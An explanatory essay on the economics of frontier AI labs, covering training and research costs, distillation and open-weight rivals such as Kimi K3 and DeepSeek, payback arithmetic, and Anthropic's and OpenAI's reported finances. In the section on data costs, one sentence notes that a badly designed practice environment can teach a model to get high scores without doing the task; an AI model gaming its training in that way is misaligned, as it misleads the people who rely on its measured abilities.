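# Can frontier AI labs recover their training costs? Distillation, open-weight models and the economics of selling AI

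## Why might a lab with billions in sales fail to recover what its models cost?

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop AI models at or near the highest level of ability available at the time. They spend billions of dollars on each generation of models and earn money mainly by charging for use. Anthropic alone took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026), an essay on how investors value AI companies. Economists, investors and engineers still disagree about whether such sales can cover the cost of the models. Competitors often reach a similar level of ability soon afterwards and at lower cost, and several, mostly Chinese, let anyone download their models.

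### How a lab makes a model and sells it

A language model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the program responds to text. Training sets the weights in two stages. In pre-training, computers process an enormous body of text for months, adjusting the weights until the model predicts that text well. In post-training, hired specialists, including physicians and mathematicians, grade the model's answers, and the model then goes through millions of rounds of practice problems, with each success or failure adjusting the weights slightly. Pre-training a new version of Claude, Anthropic's model, can cost hundreds of millions of dollars by itself, according to *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026), a Vox article republished by ChinaTechNews. Development cost also includes post-training, experiments, failed runs, data and salaries.

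Inference is the running of a finished model to answer requests. Each request occupies expensive chips and uses electricity, so the cost of inference rises with use. Labs measure use in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Business customers usually connect their own software to the model through an interface called an API and pay by the token. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, so a request with 10,000 tokens of documents and a 2,000-token reply cost 11 cents. Individuals more often pay a fixed monthly subscription for an app, so the lab bears the extra cost when they use it heavily.

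Serving costs grow with sales, but development costs do not. *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (Thompson, 2026), an essay in the business newsletter Stratechery, gives the example of a company that spends $1 million on research. That cost is the same whether the company then sells $100,000 or $100 million of its product. If serving customers takes 50 cents of every dollar of sales, the serving bill is $50,000 in the first case and $50 million in the second. The share of revenue left after the serving bill is the gross margin, and the development cost has to come out of it. A lab can therefore make money on every token it sells and still lose money as a company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described this position in August 2025, saying that OpenAI was "profitable on inference" and would be very profitable overall if it did not have to pay for training (Willison, 2025).

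Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued that losses of this sort can be a good sign. In a 2025 interview quoted in Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, he imagined a lab that trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 the lab also spends $1 billion training a successor, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, while the next model costs $10 billion. The company loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025, yet each of the first two models earns twice what it cost to train. Amodei acknowledged that this leaves out the cost of inference, which matters a good deal. If serving takes 50 cents of each dollar, as in Thompson's illustration, the first model's $200 million leaves $100 million, just enough to cover its training. Both sets of figures are hypothetical, but together they suggest that a lab may have little room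 to absorb a fall in prices.

### Costly to create, cheap to copy

Economists have long known that goods of this kind are hard to fund from sales. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) treats invention as the production of information. Information can cost a lot to produce and very little to pass on, so any buyer "can reproduce the information at little or no cost" and compete with the seller. Arrow thought patents and similar rights help only in part, because using information productively reveals some of it and staff take what they know to other firms. Inventors therefore earn less than their inventions are worth, and a market economy is likely to invest too little in invention. Arrow also argued that once information exists, society does best if everyone can use it for free, but a price of zero gives nobody a reason to produce it.

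AI models can be copied, but the copies cost money to run. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, so customers can reach it only through a paid service or app. A rival can still collect the model's answers and use them to train its own, a technique known as distillation. An open-weight model is even easier to reuse, since anyone can download its weights and run it, subject to the licence. But as Thompson points out, whoever does so avoids the development cost and still has to pay for inference. Competition from copies should therefore push the price of AI down towards the cost of serving it, but no further. That is still a problem for a lab, because the gap between price and serving cost pays for development.

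### The argument step by step

The case against recovery has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Development is expensive, and a lab has to keep repeating it. The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, cite the research firm Epoch AI, which estimates that the bill for training a leading model has multiplied by about 2.4 every year since 2016. At that rate a $100 million run becomes a $1.4 billion run three years later.
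2. Abilities spread quickly. Rivals distil the leading models, and some publish the weights of what they build, so a close substitute appears within months.
3. Substitutes push prices towards serving cost. Any cloud company can sell access to an open-weight model, including in competition with the model's own developer. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* has an example from July 2026: the Chinese lab DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for one of its models, and the cheapest outside provider charged $0.18 for the same model.
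4. Customers switch. Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe changing supplier as "a configuration change", meaning that the switching cost, whatever a customer loses or must spend in order to move, is close to nothing.
5. Therefore the lab does not recover its development cost.

A little algebra shows what each premise contributes. Let D be the development cost of a model, p the price of a million tokens, c the cost of serving them, q the number of millions of tokens sold each month, and T the number of months before a substitute takes the business away. The lab recovers its cost if

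(p − c) × q × T ≥ D.

The first premise makes D large, the second shortens T, the third shrinks p − c, and the fourth reduces q for any lab that tries to hold its price. Each can fail separately. For instance, distillation might pass on only part of a model's ability, customers might stay where they are out of caution, or lower prices might bring in so much new use that q grows faster than the margin shrinks. All four are matters of degree, so even if every tendency is real, their combined effect may be too small to stop a lab from recovering its costs.

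### From the Google memo to Kimi K3

The best-known early version of this argument came from inside a frontier lab. In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated a document titled "We have no moat" among colleagues (Fortune, 2023). A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's sense, is a lasting advantage that keeps rivals from competing away a company's profits. The research firm SemiAnalysis published the full text on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023).

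Sernau was reacting to the leak of LLaMA, a model that Meta had meant for researchers. Its weights spread across the internet in March 2023, and within weeks volunteers and universities were improving on it cheaply. One university group spent about $300 training Vicuna on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, an early case of distillation. Another, at Berkeley, spent about $100 on Koala and asked people to compare its answers with ChatGPT's. More than half the time they preferred Koala or had no preference. Sernau concluded that Google had "no secret sauce" and that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

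Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed, and events have gone against Sernau on one point. The document treats giant models as a handicap and expects small, cheaply adapted ones to win. The models Sernau admired had around 13 billion weights. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that revived the debate in 2026, has 2.8 trillion, roughly two hundred times as many. Matching the best models has turned out to require large models, and somebody has to pay to train them even when they are given away. Sernau's other claim, that free models would follow close behind paid ones, has held up much better.

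*AI's $200B Question*, published in September 2023 by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, estimated the sales needed to justify spending on AI chips. Cahn started with the $50 billion a year that Nvidia, the main supplier, looked likely to earn from the chips, doubled it to cover the rest of the cost of a data centre, and doubled it again so that the businesses using the chips could earn a 50% margin. One year's spending on chips therefore required $200 billion of sales over the life of the equipment. Cahn put AI revenue at about $70 billion, most of it generous guesses about what large technology companies might earn, which left a gap of at least $125 billion. By June 2024, in Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*, the requirement had tripled and the gap had reached $500 billion. Cahn also argued that prices might not hold up, because businesses with high fixed costs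 and low running costs, such as airlines, almost always compete their prices down to the running cost unless they have a monopoly or something near it.

These sums show how much revenue the industry is counting on, and labs are expected to bring in a large part of it. They do not measure whether a lab recovers its development cost, because they cover all AI data centres, including those that serve paying customers, and the owners of the buildings and chips would take the first losses. Cahn (2026), in *AI's $1.5T Question*, raised the yearly requirement again, to $1.5 trillion. He was also more hopeful than before, because AI coding tools and Anthropic's growth to a rumoured $60 billion in run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had made it clearer how the spending might pay off.

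Investors had already taken fright in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests at about a thirtieth of the price, according to *The Rise of Open Weights*, a history by the British software consultancy Scott Logic. Early reports put DeepSeek's budget at $5 million, but that covered only one training run. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17% and it lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any American company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. OpenAI and Microsoft said they had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but they never published it.

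Nvidia's fall that day is weak evidence that cheap copies ruin the economics of frontier AI, though people often cite it as proof. Nvidia sells chips to everyone, including imitators, and its shares fell because investors wondered whether good models would need so many chips. We can infer little from that about whether OpenAI could keep its customers. The shares also recovered, and by July 2026 Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world.

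On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which came close to the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at a lower price, and promised to publish the weights within days. Share prices fell the next day by 6.5% in Taipei and 4% in Tokyo, according to OPB's *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported a fall of 9% at SoftBank, whose shares investors often treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, and of almost 30% at Z.ai, a Chinese rival of Moonshot that also publishes its weights. The fall at Z.ai suggests that investors feared for anyone selling models, not only for the American companies. The Next Web also listed weak results at Netflix, war in Iran and worries about interest rates among the causes.

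Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) described a settled pattern in which American labs release a model, Chinese firms allegedly distil it and an open-weight version follows, and called this "not sustainable for the frontier labs". Gryc (2026), in *Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, and Anthropic's (potential) Unravelling*, thought Anthropic was particularly exposed because it sells models but does not own the infrastructure they run on. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, who wrote before Kimi K3 appeared, make the fullest sceptical case. They accept that labs may report a profit, but argue that competition will pass most of AI's value on to its users and that open-weight models just behind the frontier limit what a lab can charge.

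Thompson thinks the frontier labs will be fine, partly because tokens from different models are not worth the same. Kimi K3 reportedly needs many more tokens than Sol to reach an answer, which can cancel out its lower price per token. Nicolas agrees with the sceptics on nearly everything about individual models, including that the price of any given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, but doesn't think the same conclusion applies to the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI release a new model roughly every eight weeks, by Nicolas's count, while open-weight developers take three or four months to catch up, so there is always a newer model that customers will pay extra for.

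Garicano and Saa-Requejo would reply that a lab that depends on staying ahead must keep spending its profits on the next model. Their precedent is EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel prize for the work in 1979, but by 1980 EMI needed a rescue, having spent everything it earned from the scanner on keeping its lead.

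## What does a frontier model cost to develop, and how long does it have to earn that back?

Whether a lab ends up like EMI depends on how much its models cost to develop and how long customers keep paying for them. Labs rarely publish accounts for individual models, so outsiders estimate both from computing power, company filings and executives' remarks. Cost estimates can differ a thousandfold, usually because people count different things.

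### What goes into the bill

People most often quote the price of the final training run, which produces the weights that a lab sells. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) collects estimates for four generations of OpenAI's models.

| Model | Year of release | Estimated training cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | $43,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4–5 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $60–100 million |
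| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | about $500 million |

From GPT-3 onwards, the cost estimates grow by a factor of about 2.7 a year, close to the 2.4 that Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite from Epoch AI for leading models in general.

The final training run is usually the smaller part of a frontier model's development cost. Most of the compute (processing power) that labs such as OpenAI pay for goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Researchers often can't tell from a small trial whether a new training method will still help in a large model, so the lab has to test it at larger sizes, and it pays for the ideas that fail as well as those that work. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (which also trades as Z.ai), two Chinese labs with less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute spending between them, also spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even though they can imitate methods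 that other labs have already tested. Epoch AI considers research costs the main reason AI companies were not yet profitable in April 2026.

Experiments also need people to design them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, a lab that doubles its compute and keeps the same staff makes 37% more progress, while a lab that doubles both makes twice as much. Epoch AI puts the pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, so a thousand of them would cost around $350 million a year.

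Data costs are harder to estimate. Besides the specialists who grade answers, labs pay for practice environments, in which a model attempts tasks and software scores the results. Anthropic runs thousands of these, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the company's latest research disclosures. Someone has to build and check each one, because a badly designed environment can teach the model to get high scores without doing the task.

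Some models reach customers late or never. Epoch AI mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning Llama 4 Behemoth. In December 2026 Anthropic revealed three internal models, dating from August, September and November, that it had not released. Anthropic gets some value from the strongest by using it in-house, but no customer is paying for any of the three yet.

### Why DeepSeek's $6 million covers only one run

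DeepSeek's famous figure of $5.576 million leaves out nearly all of these costs. It comes from the technical report on V3, the model that DeepSeek later developed into R1. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million chip-hours used in V3's training run by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It stated in the report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1.

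Grogan nonetheless puts R1's training cost at under $6 million and compares it with Amodei's April 2024 forecast that a single training run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. By that comparison, DeepSeek spent about a thousandth of the forecast amount, and Grogan takes this to refute the idea that training costs protect the leading labs. But Amodei was forecasting the cost of much larger models that nobody had yet trained, whereas R1 matched OpenAI's o1, which already existed.

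Comparing R1 with o1 gives a smaller gap. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train and guesses, with much less confidence, that o1 took about 4 × 10^25. A tenfold saving is still impressive, and Grogan credits it to published techniques that any lab could use, such as a design that activates only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion weights at a time. If DeepSeek, like MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spent more on experiments than on the final run, its compute bill alone was more than twice the widely quoted cost of that run.

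### Cheaper runs, but not necessarily cheaper research

Amodei's forecast has turned out too high for most of Anthropic's own models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high and that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in ability.

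A run of 10^26 operations is 25 times the size of R1's, so at DeepSeek's efficiency and rental price it would cost about $140 million. Anthropic uses different chips and methods and pays different rents, so the real figure could easily be half or double that. Even double would be a small fraction of $5 billion.

Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, but Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more computation, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a LessWrong reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Nesov guesses that the next one, whose pre-training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, which would cost about $2 billion at the same rough price.

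Other labs may also need more compute than Anthropic does. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks the company trains more efficiently than its competitors but cannot see their figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Grogan notes that OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

Labs have found ways to improve a model without repeating pre-training, the most expensive stage. 机器之心 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored the same on Anthropic's measure of pre-training quality but 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on its index of overall ability, so the gains must have come mostly from post-training. One would also expect identical pre-training scores if a lab built several products on a single pre-trained base, and those products would then share the cost of that base.

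Development as a whole may not have become cheaper, because the savings come from better algorithms, which labs find by running experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, generating training data and post-training. Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.4 times a year covers only the cost of training a model. Research spending could be rising much faster or much more slowly, so the rate is now a poor guide to what a lab has to recover.

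### How long does a model earn?

More than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models six months old or less, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), an analysis of the prospectus for the company's planned stock-market listing (*Form S-1*, 2026). At first sight, this suggests that a model has about half a year to pay for itself before its sales collapse.

Growth explains much of this, however. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, according to accounts summarised in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If the models on sale in the first quarter had still brought in $4.7 billion in the third, and newer models had brought in the rest, the newer models' share would have been 72%. That share would have reached Azhar's 80% if sales of the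 older models had fallen by a little over a quarter.

Customers also leave old models for newer ones from the same lab. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in August and Fable 5.2 after that. When a customer switches to a newer version, the older one stops earning money from them, but Anthropic keeps the customer. If the three versions share a pre-trained base, Anthropic can keep recovering the cost of that base for as long as any of them sells.

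Losing a customer to a rival is much worse. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note by the investment research firm, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, at six to 12 months. That is an analyst's judgement, and the lead over another frontier lab can be much shorter. In November 2026 Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on Anthropic's ability index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, although Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the form available to the public. A frontier rival with high costs may not cut prices as sharply as the seller of an open-weight copy, so the length of the lead matters most when the company that catches up will sell for much less.

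### The payback condition

The simple condition for recovering a model's cost used one price for the whole of its earning life. A more general version adds up sales less serving costs month by month. Writing S for a month's sales, C for that month's serving costs, T for the number of months on sale and D, as before, for development cost, the lab recovers its cost if

(S₁ − C₁) + (S₂ − C₂) + … + (S_T − C_T) ≥ D.

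The price can now change partway through, which is what happens when a rival arrives.

In an example with invented numbers, a model costs $3 billion to develop and sells for six months. Sales are $1.5 billion a month and serving costs are $0.6 billion a month, which leaves the lab $0.9 billion a month to recover the development cost. If no rival appeared, the payback period would be 3.3 months.

Suppose a rival matches the model, the price halves and the lab sells the same volume as before. Monthly sales drop to $0.75 billion while serving costs stay at $0.6 billion, so the lab has $0.15 billion a month left to pay for development instead of $0.9 billion, a drop of 83%. Whether it recovers its development cost then depends on how many months it had before the rival matched the model.

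| Lead before the match | Sales less serving costs over six months | Result after $3bn of development |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.90bn | $2.10bn short |
| 2 months | $2.40bn | $0.60bn short |
| 2.8 months | $3.00bn | break-even |
| 3 months | $3.15bn | $0.15bn over |
| 6 months (no match) | $5.40bn | $2.40bn over |

Each month of lead is worth $750 million here, and about four more weeks would turn a clear loss into a small profit. A lab would therefore have good reason to spend heavily on delaying its imitators.

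The size of the price cut matters even more. If the price fell by a quarter instead of a half, the lab would keep $525 million a month after the match and would recover the $3 billion without any lead. If the price fell to the serving cost, it would need a lead of 3.3 months. A lower price might also attract more use, and if usage doubled when the price halved, the break-even lead would shorten to two months, even with twice the serving bill. With the price halved and usage unchanged, a development cost of $3.6 billion would raise the lead to 3.6 months. The argument that copying ruins the labs therefore holds only if the match comes quickly, the price falls steeply and customers don't respond by using much more.

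### Profitable models in a company that loses money

Amodei's hypothetical lab earns $2 for every $1 it spends on training, but it loses more money each year because each new model costs ten times as much as the last. In general, if each model earns r times its training cost after subtracting the cost of serving it, and its successor costs g times as much to train, the company takes in more than it spends only when r is greater than g. In Amodei's example, r is 2 before subtracting serving costs and g is 10.

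The illustrative model with a three-month lead returns $3.15 billion on $3 billion, so r is 1.05. If development costs grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, a successor six months later costs about $4.6 billion. The company is then $1.5 billion short in the half-year when it pays for that successor, even though each model makes a small profit. If no rival had matched the first model, it would have returned $5.4 billion, more than enough to pay for its successor.

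Amodei is therefore right that a company can lose money overall even when its models are profitable. But a company with a series of profitable models can still be at risk, because when costs grow fast, the newest model costs far more than the earlier ones. In Amodei's numbers, the first two models make profits of $100 million and $1 billion, and the third costs $10 billion. If the third earned back only $8 billion, its $2 billion loss would leave the company $0.9 billion down overall. The slower costs grow, the less a company depends on a single model, so Kaplan's evidence about cheaper runs is good news for labs if research spending is also slowing.

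Another weakness of accounts for a single model is that the lab chooses which costs to include. In the example, early sales would cover the $140 million final run in about five days. Covering the model's share of experiments, failed runs, data and salaries as well might take months. Any division of these costs is partly arbitrary, because experiments in one year can also improve models released the next, and several products may share a base model. A claim that each model is profitable means little until the lab explains which costs it has counted.

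Company-wide accounts avoid that choice because they include every cost, but a single quarter can mislead. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 while developing later models, as one would expect if r had overtaken g. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of compute on expensive short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. The donation charge is unrelated to the cost of developing models, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit.

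### Can a lab stop and collect?

Amodei's defence assumes that a lab could eventually slow its spending and keep earning from what it has built. Garicano and Saa-Requejo disagree, arguing that rivals catch up as soon as growth slows: "They cannot stop and harvest, that is the logic of the race." If they are right, spending on the next model is more like a running cost of keeping current customers than an investment in growth, and the company-wide loss is the right figure to use.

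For the illustrative lab, stopping development looks attractive at first. With a three-month lead, it makes $150 million on each model over six months. If it cancelled the successor and kept its customers at the halved price, it would make $150 million every month with no development costs. It could lose most of those customers and still be better off than if it kept developing models.

But the price would have to stay where it was, and Nicolas estimates that the price of any given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, the lab's monthly sales would drop from $0.75 billion to the $0.6 billion cost of serving in about five weeks, and it would earn roughly $80 million above serving costs in total. Serving costs also fall as chips and software improve, and if they kept pace with prices, the lab could keep earning a margin for much longer. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's claim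 therefore depends on prices falling faster than serving costs, at least for a lab that has given up its lead.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI do the research that produces better AI. He also concludes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Companies have legal reasons to list every danger in a prospectus, so the warning is weaker evidence of what Anthropic expects than it seems. Anthropic has also signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It would presumably still owe that money if it stopped training, although it could use many of the same chips to serve customers.

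The revenue figures also partly support Garicano and Saa-Requejo. The rapid growth of 2026 has come with a steady supply of new models, which Azhar thinks set it off. But a lab could survive without growing that fast. Anthropic's older models may have kept most of their sales, which is consistent with the calculation from Azhar's figure. A lab that stopped developing new models would need only enough customers to cover its serving costs and a much smaller staff. It would be worth far less than its investors hope, but it could still recover what it had already spent.

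On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and on making its models behave as intended. Six weeks is a third to a half of the time open-weight developers take to catch up, by Nicolas's count. The delay may do Anthropic little harm, because its strongest unreleased model scored 186.3 on its ability index, well above Fable 5.2's 179.4, and it could release that model in the meantime. A lab without a stronger unreleased model would be giving up part of its lead.

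## Are the labs recovering their costs today?

On the available figures, Anthropic's sales cover nearly all its costs, while OpenAI spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns. Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026, with accounts for the first half of the year. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added the third quarter a week later. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from journalists who have seen documents written for investors.

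### Anthropic's income, line by line

A company's operating result is its revenue minus all its business costs, including research, but before interest, tax and changes in the value of its debts. Rijo reports Anthropic's result for the first half of 2026 and for the second and third quarters, so the first-quarter result can be found by subtracting the second quarter from the first half. Anthropic also gives an adjusted result, which leaves out pay in shares and the charge for matching employees' donations to charity. The adjusted row below draws on Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, for the first half, on Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, for the second-quarter margin, and on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) for the third quarter.

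| Anthropic, 2026 ($bn) | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Operating expenses | 6.4 | 10.6 | 17.5 | 34.5 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Adjusted operating result | −0.6 | +2.2 | +2.5 | +4.1 |

Over nine months, Anthropic's revenue covered about 96% of its costs, including research on models it had not yet sold. The figures are unaudited, but they come from a document for which the company is legally responsible.

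In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*) and $9.7 billion on research and development. It spent about $4.9 billion on everything else, such as sales, marketing and administration. For each dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving, 60 cents on research and 30 cents on the rest, or $1.04 in total.

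Anthropic's revenue less serving costs came to $13.9 billion, which covered the $9.7 billion it spent on research in the same six months and left $4.2 billion. This is a harder test than whether each model repaid its own development, because the research money went largely on successors to the models then on sale. But Anthropic passes only if its other $4.9 billion of costs is excluded. Some of that was probably spent on winning the sales, and subtracting all of it leaves the company $0.7 billion short.

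Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as spending on computing and infrastructure alone, which cannot be right. Adding the cost of serving customers would bring Anthropic's compute bill for the first half to about $12.1 billion. Tully puts second-quarter compute at $5.6 billion, which would leave $6.5 billion for the first quarter, but Anthropic's total expenses that quarter, including salaries, were only $6.4 billion. Unconfirmed compute totals of $18.8 billion for the first nine months and $9.9 billion for the third quarter also conflict with Kahn's description, since they imply $8.9 billion for the first half. The $9.7 billion is most likely the entire research budget, including pay and data. If the unconfirmed totals are right, research compute was at most about $6.5 billion of that, but the exact split is unresolved.

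### What an 85% gross margin leaves out

Anthropic's serving costs of $2.4 billion on sales of $16.3 billion give a gross margin of 85%, the figure in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The margin was only about 12% in the first half of 2025. Revenue was then $1.16 billion, and serving costs were about $1.0 billion, based on Kahn's report that they rose 135% over the following year.

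Anthropic's higher margin gives it much more protection against falling prices than the illustrative lab in the previous section had. If serving costs stayed the same, halving the price would cut what Anthropic has left after those costs from 85 cents per dollar of current sales to 35, a fall of 59%, against 83% for that lab. That is still a severe loss, but prices would have to fall by 85% before Anthropic earned nothing on each token.

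Anthropic also reports what it calls compute efficiency, the revenue it earns for each dollar it spends on computing, including research. In the last quarter of 2025 this was below 70 cents, according to Tully, so revenue did not cover the cost of computing. By the second quarter of 2026 it was $2.08. That quarter, Anthropic spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and 43 cents on everything else, leaving an operating profit of about 8 cents.

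If the unconfirmed third-quarter figure of $9.9 billion is right, compute efficiency fell to $1.72. A fall of about that size would fit the rest of the accounts. The adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%, which Nolan attributes largely to the $5.0 billion of short-term compute. Anthropic does not say how much more this costs than capacity it books years ahead. If long-term capacity would have cost a third less, Anthropic would have saved about $1.7 billion in the quarter and its adjusted margin would have been around 24%. It expects to make such savings as its own dedicated data centre capacity comes into use, but that capacity will not restore the $600 million of revenue it gave up through price cuts and discounts.

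Anthropic's gross margin may also leave out the share of sales that its cloud partners keep. Many businesses buy Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, published before the prospectus was public, explains that Anthropic counts everything those customers pay as revenue and records the partner's share as a sales and marketing expense. American accounting rules allow this.

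Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20 (an invented share), and answering the customer's requests costs $15. Anthropic's method leaves the $20 out of the direct costs of the sale, which gives a gross margin of 85%. Including it would lower the margin to 65%. The operating result is the same either way, but the difference matters for judging how far prices can fall, because Anthropic has to pay the cloud company as well as the cost of answering requests on every such sale.

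The adjusted results also slightly overstate the company's profit because they exclude share-based pay. Researchers would want more cash if they didn't receive shares, so the shares are a development cost. Adding back only the donation charge gives a third-quarter profit of $1.4 billion, or about 8% of revenue, which is probably the fairest single figure for the quarter.

### The $104 billion loss and the money in the bank

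Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion. The Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of it to an accounting adjustment on financing agreements. The agreements are mainly convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may exchange the loan for 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $300 billion, the investor's claim is worth $3 billion, and the company has to record a $2 billion loss that involves no cash payment. The real cost falls on the other shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the company after the exchange. Anthropic recorded a loss of this kind because investors came to think it was worth far more. Mowshowitz treats these loans as effectively already converted into shares.

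Without the $94 billion, the loss is still about $10 billion, of which only $1.3 billion is the operating loss. The rest also arose outside the operating business, nearly all of it in the first half. It could include real financing costs, so the difference between the net loss and the operating loss may not be entirely on paper.

Cash flow is harder to distort than profit. Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in net cash in the first half of 2026, according to Tully. It spent $482 million on equipment and buildings, which left about $3.45 billion. Cash from operations over the nine months was $6.6 billion, according to an unconfirmed figure. A company can have positive cash flow while making an operating loss because some expenses, such as shares for employees, use no cash, and customers may pay before suppliers send their bills.

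Mowshowitz has perhaps the most direct measure of whether Anthropic has recovered its past costs. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it has used only about $10 billion of investors' money. Tully counts $122 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of June, which would put the amount used at $19 billion. In either case, customers have paid for most of what Anthropic has spent. If cash kept coming in at the first-half rate, the company would recover the rest in one and a half to three years.

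It probably won't keep coming in at that rate. Until now, Anthropic has mostly rented computers from cloud companies, which bought the chips. Tully reports that Anthropic will now buy the chips for some data centres itself, and that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. Its low spending on equipment in the first half is therefore a poor guide to the next few years.

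### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, a shortfall of almost $21 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Wall Street Journal, puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at about $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, up from a loss of $10.1 billion in the second quarter. OpenAI therefore lost about as much in those six months as in all of 2025, even though the 2026 figures leave out pay in shares, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter alone.

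OpenAI's loss shrank from 150% to 109% of revenue. Anthropic's adjusted result for the same quarter, which also leaves out share pay, was a profit of 15% of revenue. OpenAI's total does not separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research, so it doesn't show whether Altman was right that OpenAI makes money on inference. A loss of this size could come from a company that earns a large profit on every request and spends enormously on research, or from one that loses money on many of its users.

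Whether OpenAI is on its way to covering its costs depends on how one projects its growth. The reported margins imply that revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters, while expenses, not counting share pay, rose by $4.1 billion. If both keep rising by the same number of dollars, the loss will grow by $0.8 billion every quarter. But revenue rose about 49% and expenses about 24%, and if those rates continued, OpenAI would be within a few percent of breaking even by the third quarter of 2027. It would then need revenue of nearly $49 billion a quarter, about five times what it has now. Anthropic's growth dropped from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which suggests that such rapid growth is hard to sustain.

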